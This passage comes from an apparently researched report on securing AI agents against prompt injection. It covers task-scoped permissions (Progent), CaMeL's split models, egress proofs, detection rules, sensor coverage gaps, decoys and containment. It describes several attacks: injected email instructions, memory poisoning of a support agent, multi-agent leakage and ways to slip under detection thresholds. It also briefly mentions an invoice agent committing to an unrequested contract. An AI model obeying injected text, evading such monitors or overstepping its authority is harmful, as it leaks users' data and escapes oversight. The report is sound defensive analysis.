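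That judgment about current language models is unproven, but the advice based on it seems sound even if the judgment is too pessimistic. David C recommends limiting the agent's actions with controls that don't depend on a language model, and distrusts any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model. The NCSC also recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need several attempts.

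### Permissions for one task

Progent, a system from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), applies least privilege separately to each task. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy, a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary software then checks every call against the policy and refuses any call that no rule allows.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy only lets the agent search for that email. The agent finds that the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so it needs permission to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the policy narrows to allow posts to that account only. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.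 The policy doesn't allow the agent to send email, so the software blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

The difficulty is that the legitimate to-do list and the malicious instruction both arrive by email and both call for new permissions. Progent handles this by comparing the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

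A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that it allows nothing new. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, decides whether this holds. Any other change needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, even if an attacker has fooled the model that writes the policies.

Using GPT-4o, Shi and colleagues found that Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, with little change in the tasks completed, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. These results came from a setting that automatically approved every expansion of permissions, to represent a careless user. The guarantee about shrinking permissions therefore contributed nothing to the 1.0%, which depends on how well the model wrote its policies. With the first policy frozen, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks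 succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer's workload would have been manageable.

Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 28.0% for PIGuard. Progent reduced utility by at most 7 percentage points, a much better trade-off than the classifiers offered. DRIFT also restricts tool calls, and it uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. Adaptive attacks more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on every model, though only from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. With DRIFT, the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fell from 70.2% to 45.6%.

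Even a 1% success rate can be too high when an attacker can keep trying. If each malicious ticket had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because some attacks in a benchmark nearly always work and others nearly always fail. Repeating a failed attack therefore gains little, but an attacker who finds one that works can keep using it. When a correct rule blocks an action, repeated attempts are no more likely to get through.

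A correct rule is therefore valuable, but someone has to write it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that writing policies by hand is error-prone. If the support agent's policy allowed every database query, rather than only those about the customer who filed the ticket, the theft would succeed even if Progent enforced the policy perfectly. On ASB, most of the remaining attacks worked because the malicious tools' names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

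Progent also doesn't address harm that an agent can do using only the permissions its task needs. For instance, an attacker might persuade a shopping agent to prefer one of several valid products, or mislead the user through the agent's written answer.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach is to have the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted content. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the agent into two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, without seeing the emails or web pages involved. A quarantined model reads those, for example to summarize them, but has no tools. Its answers are stored in variables, which the program can pass along but the privileged model never reads. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data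 came from, and can check a security policy before each tool call.

Untrusted text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step that the program doesn't contain. This holds even if the quarantined model follows injected instructions. The data itself is still untrustworthy. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, a malicious calendar entry can't make the agent email someone else, but it can change what the boss reads. Preventing that also requires a policy on data.

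Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They set no policies on data, so the test covered only the fixed program. Average attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from the two most vulnerable models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%).

On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This is partly because the privileged model has to write a program to process results it hasn't seen. The testers had to add descriptions of each tool's output format to get reasonable performance. The earlier *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. Ma and colleagues,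 however, found that CaMeL reduced task completion more than any of the other nine defenses they tested on four of five models, though it was the most effective defense overall. The newer results probably give a better estimate of the loss in task success, which seems to be shrinking as models improve at planning.

The attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the same gap. In one demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, a coordinating agent has them summarized, and a notification agent sends the summary. An instruction hidden in the database can't change what the first two agents do. But the coordinating agent includes the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treats that message as a request from its own user and also sends the applicants' details to an outside address.

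Each agent in that system individually satisfied CaMeL's guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, the guarantee fails for any multi-agent system in which some tool returns untrusted data. Their fix gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter enforces the separation. With this fix, none of the attacks succeeded, but task success fell by another 3.2 points on average.

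CaMeL is one example of a broader idea. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to build agents like this:

- The agent picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results.
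- The agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data.
- A separate model examines each document and can return only something simple, such as yes or no.
- A privileged model directs a quarantined one, as in CaMeL.
- The agent writes a complete program in advance, also as in CaMeL.
- The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer, so that the prompt can't influence the wording.

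The paper applies these patterns to ten imagined products and discusses the trade-offs, but it reports no measurements. A customer-service chatbot with a fixed menu of actions could send a link to the last order or to the password settings, but it would refuse any reasonable request that its designers hadn't thought of. A fixed list of commands may not be enough to secure an assistant that organizes files, because an agent limited to finding and moving files could still find private ones and move them to a public drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can give reliable safety guarantees.

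Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same concern into a rule of thumb. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The rule is close to Willison's "lethal trifecta", but it also covers damage without theft, such as deleting files. An email assistant could satisfy it by reading only email from trusted senders, by having no access to private data, or by sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change which capabilities it has partway through a session. For example, it might search the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

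The support agent needs all three properties, so under Meta's rule a person must supervise it. At one ticket a minute, that person would have 60 replies an hour to check. Meta acknowledges that users may blindly confirm a warning, and that some valuable uses, such as background processes, don't fit the rule well. Another option is to weaken one of the properties. David C cites a suggestion, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that an agent processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. For the support agent, this amounts to the query limit that Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend.

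### Cutting off the way out

Egress control tries to prevent data from leaving, rather than to stop the injection. The most precise results here are proofs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents that follow a fixed plan while an attacker chooses what the language model does with any injected instruction. The attacker should learn no more from such an agent than from a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text.

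To make this exact, suppose that a secret could have either of two values. The agent leaks that pair of values if the attacker, sending the same input in both cases, would see different messages. Dongol calls an agent relatively secure if

leaks(agent) ⊆ leaks(reference agent)

The test allows disclosures that the user wanted. If Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injected instruction to send the calendar reveals only what an ordinary request would have. An injection that makes the assistant include a password reset code reveals more than that, so it fails the test.

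Dongol's main theorem is that an agent is relatively secure if it permanently loses every tool an injection could call as soon as it first reads untrusted content. This holds whatever plan the agent follows and however obedient its model is. Suppose Alice asks an agent to look up her account number and summarize an email, and the email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number. The request fails if the system removed web access when the agent opened the email. An agent that reads the email, then a secret, and only then loses its sending tool can leak the secret before the tool is removed. Removing the tool between the email and the secret isn't enough either, because the agent may already hold other private data when it reads the email.

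A proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, verified the theorem. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the model's timing doesn't depend on the secrets. It also requires the real system to meet seven conditions. For example, the agent must have no route to its tools except through the monitor that enforces the rule, an attacker mustn't be able to see refused requests, and displaying a reply mustn't load an image from the attacker's server. Another condition is that starting a new session must erase everything the model retained from untrusted content. The memory attack on the support agent violates this condition because the malicious entry survives from one ticket to the next.

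Relative security also has a weakness as a standard, because its basic definition ignores how much a single query reveals. Suppose a support agent will confirm whether a phone number given by a caller matches the one on the account. An attacker could tell any two possible numbers apart by guessing one of them, so under Dongol's basic definition, an injection that made the agent reveal the number would add no new leak, even though it would save the attacker many guesses. Dongol also defines a stricter version for cases where the amount revealed by one query matters.

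Removing outgoing tools prevents the agent from sending anything after it reads, so the support agent could read a ticket but not answer it. The theorem doesn't measure this loss of function because the reference agent loses the same tools, and even an agent that could do nothing would pass.

Human approval can restore the ability to send, but its safety depends on what the person approves. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply and the system permits one email. An injected instruction uses up that permission to send private data, and the system then refuses Alice's own message. Approving the exact text prevents this but still leaves a very small leak, because an attacker who can time the reply may learn whether the private data is identical to the approved text.

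When companies need outgoing access, they more often use an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. Meta suggests that a travel assistant should visit only addresses from trusted sources and never ones it composes itself, since these could contain private data.

An allowlist normally checks where data is going, but not what the data is or who will receive it. If a company permits a file-sharing service because its staff use it, an attacker can open an account there too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how an agent could hide private data in a reply the user asked it to write, where even a careful reader might miss it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that when an agent drafts replies to customers, requiring approval before it sends a message doesn't prevent disclosure through "another permitted path", so a company should also limit what the agent can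 read.

Experiments provide much less evidence on egress control than on guardrails. AgentDojo scores the agent's tool calls and doesn't test a firewall. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Only 4.7% dealt mainly with what agents do through their tools, including tool misuse and escapes from sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). Attack papers outnumbered defense papers by 3.9 to 1. Some of the missing evidence has to come from real incidents, such as the July 2026 intrusion from OpenAI's evaluations into Hugging Face, in which a network boundary failed.

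### A removed permission needs no alert

The best argument for secure design is that nobody can misuse a permission the agent doesn't have. If a support agent has no bulk export tool and can't query other customers' records, the company doesn't need a sensor or an analyst on duty to detect an attempted mass theft, however fast or slow the attack is. There are also no false alarms to investigate, although a rule that is too strict will block some legitimate requests.

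This matters most for attacks that are too fast for anyone to stop. Removing a permission also reduces task success much less than CaMeL's 21.6-point loss might suggest. That loss came from restructuring the whole agent, which a company doesn't have to do to remove unnecessary permissions. A support agent, for example, rarely has a good reason to export the whole customer table, so it should complete almost as many tasks without that ability.

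The argument weakens once the unnecessary permissions are gone. Useful agents need some dangerous permissions, and a harmful action can fall entirely within them. OpenAI describes an agent that pays invoices and notices that a subscription for signing documents is about to lapse. The vendor and amount are within its limits, so it could renew the subscription to keep the invoices moving. But renewal commits the company to a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A rule about vendors and amounts can't distinguish this from an ordinary payment. OpenAI recommends requiring separate approval for new commitments, which works if the designers foresaw that kind of commitment.

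The guarantees also depend on conditions that a company may find hard to check:

| Design | What it makes impossible | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | New permissions without approval | Every tool call goes through the check, and whoever approves new permissions is careful |
| CaMeL | Steps outside the program written from the user's request | The interpreter has no exploitable flaws, and no other agent treats the output as instructions |
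| Removing outgoing tools before the first untrusted read | New leaks through injected tool calls | The agent has no unmonitored route out and no memory of earlier untrusted text |
| Destination allowlist | Connections to unlisted addresses | All traffic passes through the filter, and the filter works |

Each condition can fail without any change to the policy. Shi and colleagues note that Progent is easy to install as a separate program between an agent and its tools, but in that setup it can't monitor tools built into the agent. Dongol observes that a calendar isn't a trusted source if outsiders can send invitations to it. The software that enforces a policy can also have ordinary bugs, and a proof about a model of an agent doesn't cover bugs in the product. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and that reason also applies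 to the system that enforces least privilege.

Detection can help with these failures, particularly if it relies on different software from the preventive control. A log entry for a connection to an unlisted address is strong evidence that the filter has failed, and an alert on it should rarely be a false alarm, because the filter is supposed to block every such connection. The invoice agent's mistake would be much harder to detect, since the record would show an ordinary payment to a permitted vendor.

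### Adoption by late 2026

Vendors had accepted much of this reasoning by late 2026, at least in their advice. In its August 2026 guide, OpenAI tells companies to limit an agent's authority to its current task, assume that the text it reads is untrustworthy and enforce limits outside the model. In the guide's example, a coding agent may propose a fix but not merge it, and separate rules block the installation of unapproved software. But this is guidance for customers, who have to set up many of these boundaries themselves, and it doesn't show what agent products enforce by default.

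Some agent products already included sandboxes, often as an option. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, can run its tool calls in a separate container for each session, but McKerchar notes that users have to turn this on. OpenClaw's documentation says this is "not a perfect security boundary" but limits the damage "when the model does something dumb". Another tool, nono, uses the operating system to block an agent's access to sensitive files, but it's meant for developers' own machines rather than agents that run remotely for long periods.

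Technical difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the delay in adopting these controls. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to the coding agent OpenHands and to two popular toolkits for building agents, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and attack success fell to around 1% on each. Those were research tests, and there is little sign that any mainstream general-purpose agent had adopted Progent's policies or CaMeL's separation as its default. One likely reason is that agents complete fewer tasks with these controls. Another is that Dongol's guarantees require a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted, whereas people value general-purpose agents partly because they can change plans in response to what they read.

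## How detections for AI agents are built and tested

Useful agents keep some dangerous permissions, so a company needs to notice when an attacker uses them. Detection engineers usually start with a harmful behavior and work out which telemetry would record it. They then write a rule or train a model to recognize the behavior, test this detector on attacks and ordinary work, tune it, and decide what should happen when it fires.

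### A rule for the support agent

Take the theft of customer data through a malicious ticket. A simple rule might raise an alert when all of these happen within ten minutes:

1. The agent opens a ticket from outside the company.
2. It reads more than 20 customer records.
3. It emails an address that isn't in the customer database.

The rule needs a way to connect telemetry from the ticket queue, the database log and the mail server. If the database log names only the agent's account, and the agent works on several tickets at once, nobody can tell which ticket led to which query. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends a single trace that links each request to the resulting model calls, tool calls and approvals.

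Ordinary work will also trigger the rule. For example, someone with a common name loses access to their email account and writes from a new one, and the agent's search for their record returns 40 people. Or a business customer asks for the past year's orders by all 60 of its staff to be sent to its new accountant.

Suppose the agent handles 1,440 tickets a day. In 30 of them it has a harmless reason to read more than 20 records, and 6 of those 30 end with an email to a new address. The full rule then produces 6 false alerts a day, which take half an hour to check at five minutes each. But if the rule relies on the mail server's log, it can't fire until the agent has sent the email, which is too late to stop the single-email attack. Dropping the email condition would trigger the alert only a few seconds earlier and raise the number of false alerts from 6 to 30 a day.

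It would be better to apply the full rule when the agent proposes the email, and to hold the message until someone has looked at it. This would make the rule a preventive control, and only 6 customers a day would wait longer for a reply.

Tuning can reduce the false alerts further. Counting only the records that the agent opens, not every name in a search result, would remove the common-name case. Raising the limit to 50 would remove it too, but an attacker could then take 50 records per ticket without setting off an alert. An attacker who knows about the email condition could also get around it by placing a small order first, which puts the attacker's address in the database.

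The memory attack never triggers this rule, because the agent reads only one record per ticket. Detecting it requires counting something else, such as the customers whose details go to the same address within an hour. If the alert fires at the fourth customer, dwell time would be about four minutes at one ticket a minute. An office manager who places orders for several colleagues would also trigger this alert.

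Engineers can test the rules by running them on a few weeks of past logs and counting the false alerts. They can also stage attacks on a copy of the system, varying the wording, speed and number of records. They should set aside some of the logs and attacks until they finish tuning, because a rule nearly always does well on the examples used to adjust it.

### What each sensor records

| Source | What it can show in the ticket attack | What it misses |
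|---|---|---|
| Tool-call log | The ticket, the size of the query and the recipient of the email | Anything the agent does without a tool call |
| Host system | Programs the agent starts, files it opens and connections it makes | Which ticket or tool call led to them |
| Network | Destinations, times and amounts of data | The content of encrypted traffic and the program that sent it |
| Identity records | Which credential opened the database, when and from where | A change in the purpose for which the agent uses its own credential |

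In the ticket attack, the agent uses its own credential and approved tools on its usual machine. The host, network and identity records may all look normal, so the tool-call log is the best source of evidence. If an attacker instead copies the agent's credential and uses it from another computer, the agent makes no tool call for the log to record. The identity records, however, show a login from somewhere new.

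Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, takes a similar view in its advice on the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. It matches its detection rules to the stages of that attack and recommends pairing host records, which can show a program collecting credentials, with cloud and Kubernetes records, which can show someone using them. Elastic also advises against trusting everything an approved agent does. A team might silence alerts about repeated software installs on a machine that builds software all day, but it should keep alerts about credential access and unusual destinations.

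Elastic used mock data to replay the intrusion through its alert-grouping product. This shows how the product would present such an attack, but it doesn't provide a detection rate or response time. Replaying records of real activity, as OpenAI did with its own monitors after the intrusion, is a stronger test.

All of these sources depend on the agent's actions passing a sensor. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) studies this problem for runtime controls, programs that check an agent's actions as they happen. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and shows which of them a control could check from different positions. One position is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to open files or use the network.

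| Position of the control | Paths it always checks, out of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tools | 1 | The full request |
| Gateway that carries all traffic to tool servers | 3 | The full request |
| Permission checks in the agent's own software | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

Kernel records cover the widest range of activity but contain the least information about each action. A record shows that a program opened a file, but not which tool call or ticket led to it, and it is mixed in with records from unrelated programs.

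Five of the paths escape every control outside the kernel:

- a tool that runs inside the agent's software and opens files or connections directly
- a request to another local program, which acts on it or passes it on
- a job that the agent hands to a scheduler to run later
- a background program that keeps running after its tool call has ended
- a request that a tool server sends back to the agent's software

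Combining the other controls doesn't help with these five, because none of those controls covers any of them. Adding a gateway to the agent's own permission checks gives more information about the same actions but doesn't cover any new ones. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified are in the positions with narrow coverage, and only one control they found enforces policies in the kernel. They based most of that classification on documentation and source code.

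To test part of this analysis, they ran 15 fixed actions through real agent software, without a language model so that every run was identical. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. Before each run, they checked that the control refused one forbidden action and logged the refusal, since a control that hadn't started properly would look like a gap in coverage. A company could similarly send its agent a harmless test ticket every day and confirm that the alert arrives.

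The setup with permission checks and a gateway checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included file writes, direct network connections and access to credentials, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven of those eight actions and stopped one. It missed the eighth and all seven tool calls because it monitors only some kinds of kernel activity. Together the two setups would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, which supports Toyoda and colleagues' recommendation to combine controls in different layers.

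The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis. The experiment also measured whether a control checked an action, which doesn't show that the control made the right decision. The gaps probably matter less for a support agent that can only read tickets, query a database and send email than for a coding agent, which can start its own programs.

### Harmless twins and short-lived agents

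A harmful action and a harmless one can leave the same record, even when a sensor records everything. Canale and Soulis (2026) examined this problem in *Detecting Shadow AI* while looking for agents that employees run on company computers without approval. Such agents are usually not meant to cause harm, but the same problem arises in detecting attacks.

They describe a running program p by its behavior β(p), such as the other programs it starts and the timing of its connections, and its identity ι(p), such as its name and the services it contacts. Programs a and b are behavioral twins if

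β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b)

A detector that uses only behavior must give the same result for two programs that behave identically. If one is an agent and the other isn't, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm.

Canale and Soulis tested this on a Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, repeating everything five times. Three of the harmless workloads ran the same scripts as three of the agents but contacted an ordinary web service, such as a software package index, instead of a language model.

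They compared two behavioral rules with their own program, Agent Detector. The narrower rule flagged any script or similar program that held an encrypted web connection and also ran system commands. The broader rule applied the same test to every program. Agent Detector also tries to identify the service at the other end of the connection. These are the outcomes in the majority of runs:

| Detector | Agents flagged, out of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, out of 9 | Precision |
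|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower rule | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Broader rule | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% |

Both rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. The broader rule also flagged the code editor and the Windows desktop program on the same laptop. A real computer runs far more harmless programs than agents, so the rules' precision there would be well below 70%.

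Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its reliability. It caught two of the 12 agents in only three runs out of five, and each scan took place seconds after an agent started, when the evidence was fresh. An earlier version raised a false alarm on a harmless script because of a setting the script had inherited, and the next version missed four agents because it looked up service names incorrectly. Canale and Soulis fixed both faults after seeing these results, so, as they acknowledge, those cases were no longer a fair test of how the program handles new situations.

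The same argument applies to the support agent. Sending 60 order records to a customer's accountant can involve the same queries, timing and message sizes as sending 60 to a thief. Adjusting the 20-record limit cannot separate the two cases, but information about who owns the address might. Canale and Soulis tested only simple rules, and they concede that richer behavioral evidence, such as the exact timing of a model's responses, could distinguish some real agents from ordinary programs.

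Timing caused other failures. Agent Detector scans a computer once an hour in normal use, and it missed an agent that ran for five seconds and ended before the scan. A five-second run at a random time has about a 1 in 700 chance of overlapping with an hourly scan. Continuous recording would capture the run, but a detector would still have to recognize it.

Another agent contacted its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. Agent Detector reported it in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans (38%). If the agent worked all day and each hourly scan had the same independent chance of catching it, at least one of the first three scans would detect it about 76% of the time. A few hours' delay may be acceptable when looking for an employee's unapproved assistant, but a thief copying 1,000 records a minute would finish long before then.

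A long connection can be hard to identify too. Some model providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector relies on a temporary list that Windows keeps of recently looked-up names. In tests of 12 such connections, the detector couldn't identify any after 295 seconds, although all were still open. It also missed an agent that reached its model through an unknown intermediary and one that ran inside a virtual machine. A full scan took 0.15 seconds, so scans could run more often, but that wouldn't catch either of those two agents.

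### Detectors that read the model's internal activity

Engineers can also train a detector on examples instead of writing a rule. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, monitor the numbers that a language model computes as it reads its input. A model processes text in a series of layers. If h(ℓ) is the list of numbers that layer ℓ produces at the end of the input, the change from one layer to the next is

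δ(ℓ) = h(ℓ + 1) − h(ℓ)

The detector compares each change with its usual value. It calculates

s(ℓ) = ‖(δ(ℓ) − μ(ℓ)) / σ(ℓ)‖

where μ(ℓ) and σ(ℓ) are the mean and standard deviation of the change on clean examples, and the bars mean the overall size of the result. A large s(ℓ) means that the layer is responding unusually. The detector combines the scores from all the layers and fires if the total exceeds a threshold, which Min and colleagues set so that about 10% of clean examples would exceed it. It needs no examples of attacks, and 200 clean examples were enough to calibrate it for most of the tests.

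They tested it on four small open models by hiding instructions in emails and in material for questions about code. It caught every injection written as ordinary text. Malicious code placed among other code was harder to catch, and the detection rate ranged from 43% on one model to 100% on another. As with harmless twins, an attack is harder to find when it looks like the material around it.

The detector decides before the model writes anything, so it could prevent even the single-email attack. Its main drawback is false alarms. Min and colleagues tested it on models with planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger activates, and found that it wrongly flagged 12% to 16% of clean inputs on average. At that rate, it would raise roughly 180 to 230 false alarms a day for a support agent that handles 1,440 daily tickets. Checking them at five minutes each would take 15 to 19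 hours, and blocking them would leave about one customer in seven without an answer. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a company renting a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

### Decoys

A decoy credential is a password or key that looks useful but no person or program has a legitimate reason to use. A company leaves it where an intruder might search, such as a configuration file, and raises an alert whenever someone tries to log in with it. Because legitimate use should be close to zero, an alert is strong evidence of an intrusion even when attacks are very rare.

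Agents make decoy credentials slightly less reliable because they read many files in normal work. A coding agent that reviews a project for exposed passwords should find the decoy, so an alert triggered by reading the file would often be a false alarm. It's better to raise the alert when someone uses the credential. An agent might still use the decoy while trying to fix a failed login, without any attacker involved, but a company would probably want to know about that too.

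Podala Narasimha describes a related tripwire for sandboxes that run code written by an agent. These sandboxes should contain no Kubernetes credentials, so a program inside one has no good reason to open the folder where such credentials are normally stored. The sample rule immediately kills any program that tries, and it needs no profile of normal behavior.

For the support agent, a company could add a fictional customer to the database, with a phone number that appears nowhere else, and block any outgoing email containing that number. This would stop the single-email attack if the stolen month of orders included the fictional customer and the attacker didn't have the agent disguise the phone numbers. It wouldn't detect the memory attack, which copies only the records of people who write in. Decoys work against attackers who search the data or take all of it, but may not detect those who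 take only the records the agent handles in its ordinary work.

### Containment without waiting for a person

In December 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance calling for faster containment of intrusions that involve AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). Automatic containment is the most direct way to do this.

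Pausing an agent's tools is quick and easy to reverse, so it suits uncertain alerts, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has copied the agent's credential and uses it elsewhere. Revoking the credential does, although some systems accept access tokens they have already issued until those expire. Revocation can also break other services that share the credential. Isolating the workload means disconnecting the agent's machine or container from the network. This also stops background programs from sending data and preserves evidence that deleting the workload would destroy.

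Podala Narasimha proposes combining these steps in a kill switch that teams rehearse. It revokes the agent's credentials, ends its sessions at the gateway, blocks its network traffic and shuts down its running copies. The paper argues that revoking the agent's identity is enough to stop it even if the program keeps running, because every action has to pass a checkpoint that verifies that identity. This follows from the design only if the agent has no way around the checkpoint. The file writes and direct connections that went unchecked in the guardscope tests are a reason to check for other routes before relying on revocation alone.

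The framework also includes circuit breakers, which hand the problem to a person. One is triggered by repeated refusals, and another when an agent repeatedly fails to repair the same thing. Podala Narasimha considers such runaway loops the most likely harm in practice, since they require no attacker. To detect attacks, the framework compares each agent's activity with that agent's past activity and raises an alert when the agent uses a new type of command, works in a new area or makes requests at an unusual rate.

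In the memory attack, if software automatically revoked the agent's mail credential one minute after the 9:04 alert, the attacker would get about five records instead of 250. But the malicious entry would still be in the agent's memory, and the theft would resume as soon as someone restored the credential. Podala Narasimha recommends recording the source of every memory entry and keeping earlier versions, so that a team can return the memory to its state before the attack.

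The paper justifies this part of the framework by arguing that "detection bounds the dwell time", but its evaluation doesn't test that claim. The evaluation consists of four attacks that the author works through on paper and a table matching defenses to threats. The author rates runtime detection as a main defense against two of the ten threats, malicious code and runaway actions, and as a supporting defense against six more. The other two are poisoned memory and agents that impersonate each other, against which the author rates it as no help. That seems slightly too pessimistic about memory, since counting the customers whose details go to one address would reveal the effects of a malicious entry.

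In three of the four worked attacks, preventive controls would stop the harm anyway, so those examples can't show what detection adds when prevention fails. The experiments Podala Narasimha proposes for later work would measure how often attacks succeed, how much the controls slow the agent down and how long people take to approve requests, but not how long it takes to detect or contain an attack.

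### Exercises that time the defenders

Better evidence on response times comes from red-team exercises, in which an organization lets a friendly team attack it. CISA ran two at the same time, one against a provider of government services and one against a water utility, and published the results in August 2026. According to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), the attackers used nearly identical methods against both.

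According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), the water utility's security staff caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. Nobody at the government organization responded. Its security tools had raised alerts, but thousands of false alarms hid the real ones. The attackers eventually read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed them. The organization learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it afterward, according to Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026).

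In the earlier example, an attacker searches for 10 minutes and then copies 1,000 records a minute. If the water utility's times ran from the moment of compromise, containment after 2 or 10 minutes would save all 50,000 records, and containment after 20 minutes would save 40,000. The government organization would lose all 50,000, even though it had received alerts.

But CISA's team took full control of the Windows network at both organizations and reached sensitive systems. At the utility, the team switched to an "assumed-breach" exercise after the staff isolated the first machines, and the staff then caught only some of the team's later activity (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*). Fast containment stopped the initial attack but didn't protect the utility from an attacker who got further in.

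Comparing two organizations can't show how much of the difference came from detection, since they also differed in staff, systems and management. It does suggest that having an alert matters much less than having someone act on it. CISA's recommendations are consistent with this. Bennet lists better alert filtering and fewer internal barriers to a response among the main lessons.

An earlier exercise had a worse outcome. In 2023, CISA attacked a federal agency without warning its defenders, partly to measure how long a real intruder could remain on the network. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that nobody noticed for five months and that the agency wasn't properly analyzing alerts from its computers each day. SecurityWeek's *CISA Red Team Exercise Finds Critical Vulnerabilities in Federal Civilian Agency* also mentions poor log collection and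 a reliance on "known-bad" detection, which looks for signs of attacks defenders have seen before. A new attack, or an agent misusing its ordinary tools, could easily show none of those signs.

These exercises used human attackers against conventional networks, so the times may not apply to AI agents. The experiments on agents measure coverage, detection rates or false alarms, and stop before anyone responds. None of the tests estimates how much damage detection prevented.

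A company could measure both for its own support agent. It would set up a copy of the agent with fictional customers, submit a malicious ticket without telling the staff on duty, and count the records leaked before the attack is contained. It would then repeat the attack with the alerts switched off to see how many records are leaked without detection. The difference between the two counts would be the damage avoided.

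## What breach statistics show about dwell time

Several companies that investigate break-ins or insure against them publish yearly statistics covering hundreds of attacks. Nearly all of these attacks didn't involve an AI agent, and most of the publishers sell detection or response services. Still, the statistics are the main evidence on whether real attacks, as opposed to exercises, do less damage when they are detected sooner.

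### From 416 days to 14

The best-known figures on dwell time come from Mandiant, an incident-response company owned by Google Cloud. Clients hire Mandiant after an intrusion, and its investigators work out when the attacker got in and when someone first noticed. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the targeted attacks the company investigated in 2025, so about half of them went unnoticed for longer.

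The median dwell time was 11 days in 2024. Before that it had fallen for more than a decade, from 416 days in 2011 to 24 in 2020 and 10 in 2023, according to earlier editions.

The median dwell time in 2025 was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. These workers have real accounts and a reason to use them, much like the legitimate users whom James P. Anderson Co. considered difficult to detect in 1980.

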